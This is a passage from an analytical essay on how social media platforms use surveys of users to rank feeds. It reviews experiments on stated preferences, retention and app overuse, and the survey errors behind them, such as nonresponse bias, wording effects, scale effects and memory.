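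If Meta asked the woman who watched the late-night video about a celebrity's divorce whether it was worth her time, she would say no, and a model trained on that question would learn to demote such videos for her. If Meta asked whether she was likely to come back for more, she might well say yes, because she knows her habits, and a model trained on that question would learn to boost them. Both answers would be honest, just as someone trying to use an app less can correctly predict that they will fail.

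Still, there is a reasonable case for retention. People choose whether to open the app the next day some time after watching the video, and in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues the reflective self makes that choice. A question that predicts it could therefore be closer to someone's considered judgement than their watch time is. Answers to the question also had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to "worth your time", so people who expect to return mostly think well of what they saw. The two questions agreed most on learning and do-it-yourself videos, so the retention question can't often penalise useful videos that give viewers no reason to come back, such as one on fixing a dripping tap.

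But Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out habit, which is the main reason to doubt that returning reflects a considered choice. Dropping the "worth your time" question because it doesn't predict next-day return also assumes that a good question should predict it. A person can waste an evening on an app and return the next morning because their friends are there, so their answer may describe the evening accurately without predicting their return.

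The comparison of the three questions also doesn't show which one would raise retention most if a platform ranked by it. "Matches your interests" did not significantly improve the next-day predictions, yet Meta reports that ranking Reels by predicted answers to that question improved retention. Both results can be true, because one person's answer about one video may be a weak predictor of whether they return, while slightly better choices across thousands of videos can bring a few more people back. Meta would have to rank by each question in a live test to find the best one, and Bakhshi and colleagues did this only for their own question.

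### Whether users' and platforms' interests align

Bakhshi and colleagues argue that ranking by their survey question creates "natural alignment" between users' experience, content quality and the platform's growth, and can resolve old trade-offs between growth and responsibility. They have some evidence for this, since complaints fell while likes and sessions rose. Sessions could have fallen instead, as they did in 2020 when Facebook tested its first model for demoting posts that users called "bad for the world".

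That case is also a reason for caution, because Facebook then weakened the penalty until sessions stopped falling. Meta can likewise tune α and β, and it has little reason to launch or publish a setting that loses users. A platform that searches for a setting with no trade-off will often find one, but this doesn't show that its interests align with users' interests beyond that setting. A better test would vary the strength of the survey terms across groups of users and plot both retention and a separate measure of benefit to users. If both peaked at about the same strength, that would support Bakhshi and colleagues. If users kept gaining after retention started to fall, the platform would have to choose between retention and benefit to users.

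The separate measure matters as much as the range of strengths. It should be a question that was not used in training, and people should answer it some time after watching. Questions about whole sessions are a good candidate. One platform at the 2024 workshop suggested them as a middle way between questions about single items, whose answers are easy to influence, and questions about general well-being, whose answers hardly change. Bakhshi and colleagues also propose session-level surveys for future work.

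The tests would also have to run for much longer, closer to the 6 to 12 months over which companies compare a team's work with a holdout. The effects of quality terms at both Facebook and YouTube changed sign after the first few weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish effects on users' value in the longer run. They also toned down part of their abstract. In the October 2025 preprint, they criticised engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the published version, they changed this to future return to the platform, but kept "Long-Term User Value" in the subtitle.

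In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using item-level surveys in ranking helps retention. Meta and Kuaishou have since provided some short-run evidence, each reporting a gain of 0.03 to 0.04% over a week or two, though these figures come only from the companies. Workshop participants had also warned that the effect depends on the question's wording and on how a platform defines retention, and both vary across the new papers. There is still no clear public evidence on whether the gains last.

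Outsiders can't easily check effects this small. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is about equal to the mean, a margin of error as narrow as the one in *Retentive Relevance* requires about 110 million users in each group. Adjusting for users' past activity might reduce that to about 20 million. Independent researchers with a few thousand volunteers can't measure such a small change in retention, but they can ask those volunteers questions that a platform has no commercial reason to ask.

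## Independent experiments comparing what people say with what they do

Outside researchers can ask people to rate the posts in their own feeds, re-rank those feeds with a browser extension, or pay people to stop using an app. Their experiments show that people may use a feed much more without rating its posts much higher, and that some will pay to use an app less. But an answer and an action can concern different choices, so a gap between what people say and what they do is not always an inconsistency.

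### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order, answering yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

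Users rated the tweets from the engagement feed 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, this equals one tweet in twenty moving from "indifferent" to "yes". The difference in use is much larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed had about 38% fewer impressions per day, so those with the ranked feed had about 60% more.

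The audit shows that the increase in use is a poor guide to how much better people consider each tweet. The two figures don't show that the extra reading was worthless, because they come from different people and one is an average per tweet while the other is a total. Someone who reads 60% more tweets and likes each one about as much as before may well have got more out of Twitter.

The result for political tweets is harder to explain away. Users rated political tweets in the engagement feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, which on the same assumption is equivalent to one in seven ratings dropping a step. Cunningham and colleagues summarise this as lower ratings for political tweets in general, but the comparison is only between political tweets in the two feeds. The engagement feed's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations,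 and made readers angrier, by 0.37. Since people slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, its ranking presumably did better on other subjects. This fits Facebook's decision to stop using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

People reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement feed. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less of the other three emotions, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

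The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey, and answering several questions about each of twenty tweets is unlike scrolling past them. The design also gives only a snapshot. The chronological feed comes from accounts that people chose to follow, sometimes because the algorithm had shown them those accounts, so it doesn't show what Twitter would be like without the algorithm.

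### Ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. This feed does well on stated preference by construction, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was less partisan and less hostile too.

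But almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Suppose a Democrat's pool contains two tweets insulting Republicans and two insulting Democrats, and she says she wants to see only the first two. Ranking by her answers halves the number of insults she sees and leaves only the ones she agrees with. The third feed did not differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it made people feel about either side.

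The researchers avoided much of this problem by changing how they broke ties. The survey question had only three answers, so many tweets tied, and they had first broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility towards the other side, hostile content fell sharply, without the increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The total of each person's stated preferences stayed the same, because only tied tweets changed places. When survey answers are coarse, a ranking can therefore take account of a second criterion without doing worse on the first.

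Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues had found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking favoured people's own group, and using stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. That is possible, but a quick "yes" to a tweet that mocks one's opponents could also be a reflex.

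The third feed shows what happens when a very small pool of tweets is ranked by users' actual answers. The engagement ranking had picked half of that pool, which may have lacked civil tweets from the other side. A platform could choose from a much larger pool, but it would have to rely on predicted answers.

### Enjoying an article and being better off for it

People's answers can also conflict with each other. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they "ideally" wanted to. They trained one model on each kind of answer. Each of 6,488 new participants then got a single article, either recommended by one of the models or, in a control group, chosen at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for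 whom the two models recommended different articles. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

Participants could read the recommended article or let the researchers pick one of ten articles at random. Whatever they chose, they all then read the recommended article and rated it on seven-point scales, so the ratings aren't limited to people who wanted to read it.

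| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Reading it made them better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A platform that asked people whether they had enjoyed the article would conclude that their answers agreed with their clicks, but if it asked the same people whether the article had made them better off, it would conclude that the clicks were misleading. The gap between what people say and what they do therefore depends on the question, and a platform that decides to "listen to users" still has to choose which question to ask.

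The title overstates what the experiment measured. Minutes after reading one article, participants said they felt better off, and nobody checked later whether they were. They may also have had preconceptions about which articles are good for people, which would raise both the "ideal" answers used for training and the "better off" answers used for evaluation. Participants offered about a fifth more per month for the service with "ideal" recommendations, but they didn't have to pay it. Their willingness to return to the service was also self-reported.

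### Experiments that change real feeds

In the largest test of alternative feeds, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, all intended to reduce political hostility or inform people better. One alternative ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and posts with insults or outrage lower. Another added news from 95 credible sources.

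On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32, so the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle fits only X. People also rated their recent experiences on social media slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index. This headline figure isn't split by platform, so we can't tell from it whether the people who spent more time on X enjoyed social media less.

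The effect on experience also differed between the algorithms. Adding news lowered the experience index by 0.068 standard deviations, and replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about the parties lowered it by 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two algorithms may have pushed out posts from accounts that people follow and value. Ranking constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower did not significantly change the index, but it reduced hostility by 0.042, about as much as adding news did. A feed can apparently improve how people see their opponents even when they like the feed less, so satisfaction surveys are a poor measure of a feed's effects on society.

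The participants are also an unusual group. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis includes only those who kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. The last survey drew only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which supports comparing them but doesn't make the remaining participants typical. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so anyone who moved to the unchanged phone app would look as if they had used the platform less.

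*SwitchTube* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on YouTube, which compared a "Focus" mode, for watching what one came for, with an "Explore" mode for browsing. People rated Focus higher for satisfaction, sense of control and fit with their goals, and they also spent more time in it (a median of 145 minutes, compared with 117). People who want to use YouTube better don't necessarily want to use it less, so it would have been wrong here for a system to treat long sessions as a sign of compulsion.

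Behaviour may also follow stated wishes more closely when the feed offers more of what people asked for. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested an extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people describe in writing what they want to see more of or avoid. It prompts them to refine these descriptions as they scroll, and adjusts the feed to match. Over ten days, videos that users wanted made up 49.3% of the Compass feeds and 58.7% of watch time. In a comparison group, which could also state preferences but got no prompts, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. Going by these averages, Compass users watched a wanted video for about one and a half times as long as an unwanted one, while the comparison group watched both for nearly the same time.

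The prompts may have reminded people of their intentions, or the wanted videos may have been better. With only 15 participants, the result could also be due to chance. The comparison group refined its preferences 0.14 times per person, which matches one refinement among seven people, so the experiment probably compared eight people with seven.

Other experiments show that people can use stated preferences to shape a feed, but don't show that they are happier with the result. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked participants' own X feeds by values the participants considered important, such as caring, achievement or novelty. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the re-ranked feed from the engagement-ranked feed in a blind comparison, though less reliably when they had combined several values.

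The two orders had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.06, so they agreed on about 53 in 100 pairs of posts, where random shuffling would average 50. Ranking by engagement therefore seems nearly unrelated to people's stated values, rather than opposed to them. The blind test measured whether people recognised the feed built on their values, which they could have done without liking it.

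In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people wrote specifications for their own feeds, and in one condition they were interviewed first. A simple comparison with their old feeds showed no change in ratings, but the interview feeds ranked highest in a model that adjusted for how each person had rated the old feed. People who were interviewed also had stronger positive and negative feelings. The interview may have changed how they used the rating scale, so their ratings are harder to compare with other people's.

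### Payments and time limits

Economists distrust answers that have no consequences for the respondent, so they check them against choices that do. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Two randomly assigned treatments let them separate habit from self-control problems.

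The first treatment measured habit. For three weeks the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. They were no longer being paid to cut back, so using the apps less for a while must have reduced their desire to use them later.

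The second treatment measured self-control by letting people set a daily limit for each app. Limits took effect the next day, and people mostly couldn't override them on the spot. Someone who always does what they planned has no reason to want such a limit, because it can only stop them from changing their mind. Yet 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them to the end of the experiment, with no reward for doing so. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

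These choices support what people said in the surveys. The people who most wanted to limit themselves also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down, and both treatments had more positive effects on such people. But the surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

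People predicted their own behaviour fairly well, but the control group repeatedly underestimated its future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after reminders of its recent use. The group due to receive payments correctly predicted that its use would stay lower after the payments ended. It hardly cut down in advance to make the later reduction easier, so people can evidently know that a habit is forming and still not act on it.

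The experiment's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is a model estimate. The limits directly reduced use by 22 minutes a day. The model's estimate is 48 minutes because it includes the effect of habit, with each extra hour today making tomorrow's use more tempting. More than half of that estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

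People also vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said they had not wanted to change how much they used their phones. A platform that shortened everyone's sessions would override these people's stated wishes to serve the others.

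Using the apps less made people feel only slightly better. Paying people to cut back raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the time limits had no significant effect on it. The brief compares this with two experiments in which people gave up a platform. Four weeks without Facebook raised a similar index by 0.09 standard deviations, and in a later study five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised one by about 0.05. People can still get a lot from an app they overuse, since Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year, while a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

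### Wishing that an app did not exist

Estimates of an app's value to its users often start from how much individuals would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this measure is misleading if other people's use makes being left out unpleasant. They tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

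Each student stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers could later offer them a randomly drawn amount, but only if their answer implied they would accept it. Students did best by answering truthfully, because overstating the figure could make them miss an offer they would have liked, and understating it could get them one they would regret. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the average values for current users.

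| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student deactivates and others carry on | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student deactivates and others on campus are asked to do the same | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants on campus deactivate, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows show how much other people's use matters. The average TikTok user is $55 better off using the app than deactivating alone, but $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Deactivating alone is therefore $79 worse than deactivating along with everyone else. For Instagram the difference is $53. A lack of self-control can't easily explain these differences, because deactivating alone already keeps the student away from the app.

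Social pressure may not explain all of the difference. A student might also pay for a campus without TikTok because they think it would be good for their friends. Among people who wished for the shutdown but still used the app, 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it, compared with only 40% on TikTok, although the difference in dollars was larger for TikTok. Pressure therefore seems to explain Instagram's result better than TikTok's.

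The students' answers to a direct question partly agree with their choices. Among users, 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 57% a world without Instagram. But when money was at stake, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app. Bursztyn and colleagues report a high correlation between individual students' answers and valuations, so the answers seem to identify which students value an app negatively, even though they rank the two apps in the wrong order. The question also described a bigger change than the valuations, which covered four weeks without the app on one campus. Only 5% wished for a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the students were not simply condemning all apps.

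The average for Instagram can mislead. Users would pay an average of $6 for the shutdown, but fewer than half put a negative value on the app, so a minority with strong feelings must have pulled the average below zero. The participants were also college students, who are probably more exposed to peer pressure than most adults.

### Why a gap does not reveal the real preference

The TikTok user who needs $55 to leave and would pay $24 for everyone to leave has consistent preferences about two different situations. She wants to be on TikTok while her friends are there, but she would rather that none of them were, and she has backed both preferences with money. An experiment that compared her daily use with her answer to "do you wish TikTok did not exist?" would find a large gap, but it would be a mistake to treat either her use or her answer as an error.

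People can return to an app for reasons that don't show its feed has become better, which matters for platforms that treat retention as the best evidence of value. The student experiment shows that even a carefully considered decision to return, the kind the reflective self makes in the two-selves model, may come from not wanting to be the only one absent. The payments experiment shows that some of tomorrow's use results from today's.

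The conflict in the time-limit experiment is between two actions, setting a limit on Monday and scrolling until it stops you on Tuesday, rather than between what people say and what they do. Most participants kept their limits for weeks, although they could have changed them for the following day. This supports siding with the person who set the limit, because participants kept it after experiencing both the temptation to scroll and the evenings with the limit. If they had dropped it after a week because the evenings were dull, that would have been evidence for the other side. Plans can be mistaken as well as impulses, and whether someone keeps to a choice after trying the alternative is better evidence than whether they expressed it in words or actions.

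Random mistakes in answering could also make a person's answers and behaviour disagree even when their preferences are consistent, but they are a less likely explanation for differences between groups. If mistakes were equally common in Twitter's two feeds, they would only shrink the difference between the feeds' ratings for political tweets, whereas a systematic tendency to deny wanting angry tweets could reverse it.

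The experiment with news articles is closest to the case of the late-night viewer watching a video about a celebrity's divorce. She may report that she enjoys gossip more but feels better off after something useful, and both reports can be accurate. More data on her clicks and ratings wouldn't determine how much enjoyment she should give up for usefulness. Someone has to judge that, ideally the viewer herself. If she set a time limit, the platform would learn that she wants to watch less, but not which videos she would give up.

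## Errors in survey answers

Some gaps between answers and behaviour come from errors in the survey rather than from two real preferences about different situations. Respondents may differ from people who don't answer, and they may misread the question or misremember what they watched. A model then has to estimate what everyone else would have said, and even a perfect estimate leaves out people whom nobody asked.

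### Who answers

Suppose 10,000 people watch a video, 60% of them are satisfied with it, and the platform surveys them all. Satisfied viewers answer at a rate of 2% and the others at 1%, so the platform gets 120 favourable answers and 40 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 75% of viewers were satisfied. This error is called nonresponse bias, and surveying more people doesn't reduce it. With a million viewers the platform would get 16,000 answers, and its margin of error would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 0.7, but the estimate would still be 75%.

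The usual correction is to give more weight to groups that answer less often. This works only if people in the same group are equally likely to answer whatever they think of the video. Suppose half the viewers are under 30, and both age groups have the satisfaction and response rates above. Then 75% of the answers from each group are favourable, so any weighted average of the two groups is also 75%. Weighting by activity fails in the same way.

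The size of the bias depends on the ratio between the two response rates. Satisfied viewers outnumber the others by 1.5 to 1 and answer twice as often, so favourable answers outnumber unfavourable ones by 3 to 1. If 40% of satisfied viewers and 20% of the others had answered, instead of 2% and 1%, 75% of the answers would still have been favourable.

Comparisons between two versions of a feed are more reliable. If a new version raises true satisfaction from 60% to 62% and satisfied viewers remain twice as likely to answer, the survey result rises from 75% to 76.5%, close to the true increase of two points. But if the new version leaves satisfaction at 60% and raises the response rate among satisfied viewers from 2% to 2.2%, the survey result rises to 76.7%, so a change that didn't improve satisfaction scores higher than one that did. A platform can look for this problem by checking whether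 the new version changed the overall response rate.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) studied 8,880 customer-support conversations, only 537 of which customers had rated, and used a language model to estimate satisfaction from the transcripts. The rated conversations averaged 3.62 out of 5, and all conversations averaged 2.91, which suggests that satisfied customers answered more often. The evidence is weak because the study comes from a company that sells such analysis and because the model's estimates correlated at only about 0.65 with customers' own ratings.

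Dissatisfied employees seem to have been overrepresented in the US government's annual survey of federal employees in 2022. A third of the workforce answered, and 31% of respondents said they were not satisfied with their organisation. Weighting by agency, age, sex, location and other traits raised this to 34%. Auerbach (2025), in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, estimates the true figure at about 20%.

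Auerbach's evidence is the order in which the answers arrived. Just under 35% of those who answered when the survey opened were dissatisfied, compared with just under 27% six weeks later. A true share of 20% would produce this decline if dissatisfied employees were always twice as likely as satisfied ones to answer on a given day, because they would make up less and less of the group that hadn't yet answered. A true share of 34% would fit only if the two groups started out equally likely to answer and satisfied employees became nearly twice as likely by the end. Auerbach considers the first explanation simpler, and he finds the same pattern in 2018 and 2023. But satisfied employees might put the survey off for longer, in which case his estimate would be too low. A platform could use the method only for surveys that stay open for days, not for a question that appears under a video for a few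 seconds.

### Why more data and more weighting may not help

During the pandemic, a survey that recruited people through Facebook's feed collected about 250,000 answers a week on whether American adults had been vaccinated. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, as Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post, was off by 4. Bradley and colleagues break the error of any survey average into three factors:

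error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of answers, σ is the standard deviation of the opinion or trait being measured, and ρ is the correlation between having that opinion or trait and answering. In the example with 10,000 viewers, the square root is 7.8 and σ is 0.49, so a correlation of only 0.04 produces an error of 15 percentage points. The 160 answers are about as accurate as answers from ten randomly chosen viewers who all reply. By the same method, Bradley and colleagues calculate that the 250,000 weekly answers in April 2021 were as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

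The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. Better weighting would have helped but not fixed the problem, since a Census Bureau survey that did weight by education and race was still 14 points too high. The bias also changed over time, so it could distort trends. The Facebook survey's error was only a few points in January. Part of that survey's bias came from leaving out adults who don't use Facebook, which wouldn't matter to a platform that only wants to know about its own users.

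Weighting can even add bias when satisfaction affects the trait a survey weights by. In a hypothetical example from Auerbach, 50% of all employees are dissatisfied, as are 47% of respondents. Among respondents, 50% of supervisors are dissatisfied, compared with 20% of other staff. Each group makes up half the workforce, so weighting by rank moves the estimate from 47% to 35%, further from the true figure. This happens because satisfied people are more likely to become supervisors, while the few dissatisfied supervisors are especially keen to answer. Meta uses past activity, among other traits, to correct for who answers. Activity may work like rank in this example, since people who enjoy a feed tend to use it more.

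TikTok has published the most detail on how well such a correction works. *USM*, a paper by its engineers, describes training one model to predict who will answer a survey and using its predictions to weight the answers. The number of surveys a user has answered before is one of that model's most informative inputs. The weighting improved the main model, which predicts what people will answer. Given one person who said they disliked a video and one who didn't, the main model gave the first a higher predicted chance of dislike 76.6% of the time, up from 74.2%.

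The gain was larger among people who rarely answer, but the correction also turned a 6% overestimate of the dislike rate into a 5% underestimate. When the engineers had already improved the model in another way, the correction raised its performance only from 77.20% to 77.22%. They also had to calculate all these figures from people who did answer. Reluctant users who eventually respond may be a reasonable stand-in for those who never do, but the data can't confirm this.

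A better check is to pick a small random sample of viewers and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer. With a hundred answers, the margin of error would be about 10 points, but the estimates would centre on the true figure of 60%. The platform could also compare these answers with the ordinary survey to find the ratio between the response rates, then use it to correct its other results. However, paid viewers may watch more attentively than usual, and extra questions can put people off. According to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), members of a survey panel who hadn't enjoyed part of their last questionnaire had a 20% chance of skipping the next one, compared with 15% for the others.

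Ratings that people volunteer can be misleading because people are more likely to rate items they feel strongly about. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of users of Yahoo!'s internet radio service, in which 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. When the researchers gave each person ten random songs to rate, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer than among the songs people had rated unprompted. Some of this difference arises because the station mostly played songs it predicted they would like. Platforms avoid the problem by choosing at random which items to ask about, though Kuaishou's survey still misses videos that people left immediately.

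### Wording

Respondents may answer a different question from the one the platform had in mind. Several participants at the 2024 workshop on ranking signals told Cunningham and colleagues that asking users whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long used the indirect form because it lets people mention a reaction without admitting to it. But it also requires a guess about others. Someone with no interest in football can see that a post about a referee's mistake would enrage fans. A platform that wants to avoid showing users posts that anger them should ask about their own anger, even if some people won't admit to it. Asking whether a post is "good for the world" is even further removed from the user's own experience.

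Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. It is easiest to measure when researchers can count the behaviour. In *What the Polls Don't Show*, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves (1993) compared polls on American church attendance with counts and estimates of people in church, and concluded that actual attendance was about half of what people claimed. In *Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance*, Presser and Stinson (1998) found that claims of weekly attendance were about a third lower when people filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Surveys in a feed have no interviewer, so they avoid some of this pressure. But people may still want to think of themselves as preferring documentaries to gossip, and they know that the company records their answers.

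Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to whatever the question proposes. In an experiment described in the Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions*, 55% of people agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only 33% chose military strength when the question offered diplomacy as the alternative. Kuaishou's "Are you satisfied with this video?" names only the favourable answer. Meta asks how "likely or unlikely" people are to return, and Bakhshi and colleagues also randomised the order of the answers and included a neutral one. These precautions are sensible, but Bakhshi and colleagues don't report how much difference any of them made.

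Social desirability bias probably harms ranking more than acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement. If a user agrees with everything, the predicted answers for all her videos rise together and their order stays the same. Acquiescence does distort a model trained on many people if those who agree with everything watch different videos from the rest. Social desirability changes the order within one person's feed, for example by raising documentaries and lowering gossip. A recommender trained on such answers would show her what she thinks she ought to like, and she might leave.

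Some users tap answers at random. TikTok's engineers acknowledge that this may happen and leave the problem to future work. Random answers matter most when measuring rare complaints. If one in ten answers to a yes-or-no question is random, a true satisfaction rate of 60% would appear as 59%, but if 2% of viewers really find a video offensive, 6.8% would appear to. A platform can discard answers that come implausibly fast, but a careless answer to a one-tap question takes about as long as a confident one.

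### Scales, languages and habits of rating

Workshop participants found it hard to get anything but 4s and 5s on five-point scales. They said that "worth your time" is a low bar and doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile content from very worthwhile content. Suppose 80% of viewers give one video a 4 and 10% give it a 5, while 10% give another video a 4 and 80% give it a 5. If the platform counts both ratings as a yes, each video gets 90%. YouTube's scale with mostly superlative answers was one attempt to spread the ratings out.

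Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, tested how much the answer format matters. They asked people how safe streets looked, how much they liked paintings, or how funny animal clips were. Each person in the rating groups judged 80 items by yes or no, on a five-point scale or with a slider, and then chose between two items 20 times. When the researchers used the ratings to predict these choices, sliders predicted an individual's choices best. Yes-or-no answers best predicted how the whole group would order the items, but they predicted individual choices poorly. By these results, a platform should use yes-or-no questions to learn which posts people in general prefer, and sliders to personalise a feed.

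Participants took 6 to 8 seconds to answer each of their first slider questions, compared with 3 to 4 seconds for the other formats. They were paid to finish, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore the question. When Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumb up or down, the number of ratings rose sharply. A format that gets more information from each answer may therefore get fewer answers, perhaps from less typical users.

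With longer scales, the participants tended to choose moderate values rather than the top ones. The images had not been selected to match their tastes, as the posts in a feed are. Some of the 4s and 5s that users give on platforms may therefore be accurate, and a scale that forces people to spread out their answers would exaggerate small differences.

Answers also vary between countries and languages. TikTok's engineers found that the three most important inputs to their survey model were the user's language, region and device. People in different places may have different tastes or be offered different videos, but people in some places may also give higher ratings for the same experience. Meta had its translated questions translated back to check that they had kept their meaning. This can catch translation errors, but it can't show whether people in one place tend to rate more generously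 than people elsewhere.

The natural remedy is to compare each answer with the same person's other answers. A 4 then counts as praise from someone who usually gives 3s, and as mild disappointment from someone who usually gives 5s. However, few people answer often enough for this to work. TikTok's engineers wanted to test how well their model ranked videos for each user, but hardly anyone had answered survey questions about several videos, so they used likes, dislikes and reports instead.

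### Memory

Answering a question about a video still on the screen takes little memory, and Meta shows a playable thumbnail above its question in case the user has forgotten the video. Questions about a session or a week rely more on memory. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared people's reports of their use of phones and other media with logs. The average correlation was 0.38, so people who report using an app more do tend to use it more, but the hours they report are a poor guide to their actual use.

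A platform can measure hours of use from its own logs, but it has to ask users about experiences that no log records, such as whether they felt bullied in the past seven days. People may remember these experiences better than hours of use, because a threatening message is more memorable than the twentieth minute of scrolling. Still, the errors people make in recalling hours are a reason to ask about short, recent periods.

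People tend to judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

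If ratings of an evening on YouTube work the same way, adding ten mediocre minutes to a bad session could raise its score. A system trained on ratings of whole sessions might also learn to save a good video for the end. The platform could instead ask people how they feel at random moments and average the answers, but this would interrupt them more often. The average may not be a better measure, either, because someone may reasonably care more about how she felt when she put the phone down than about the dull stretch before it.

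People don't always give the same item the same rating twice. About 1,700 of the ratings that Marlin and colleagues collected were for songs the same person had already rated, and the two ratings mostly agreed well. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver had 118 people rate the same 100 films three times and found middling opinions less stable than strong ones. This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict survey answers. If people's first and second answers about the same items have a correlation of 0.64, even perfect predictions of their true opinions would have a correlation of only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with their answers from a single survey. Averaging several answers from each person reduces the noise, but people remember what they said last time, and their tastes may have changed between surveys.

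### Reasons

People are less reliable about why they chose something than about whether they liked it. In the best-known demonstration, from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what usually makes someone like a thing, much as an observer would.

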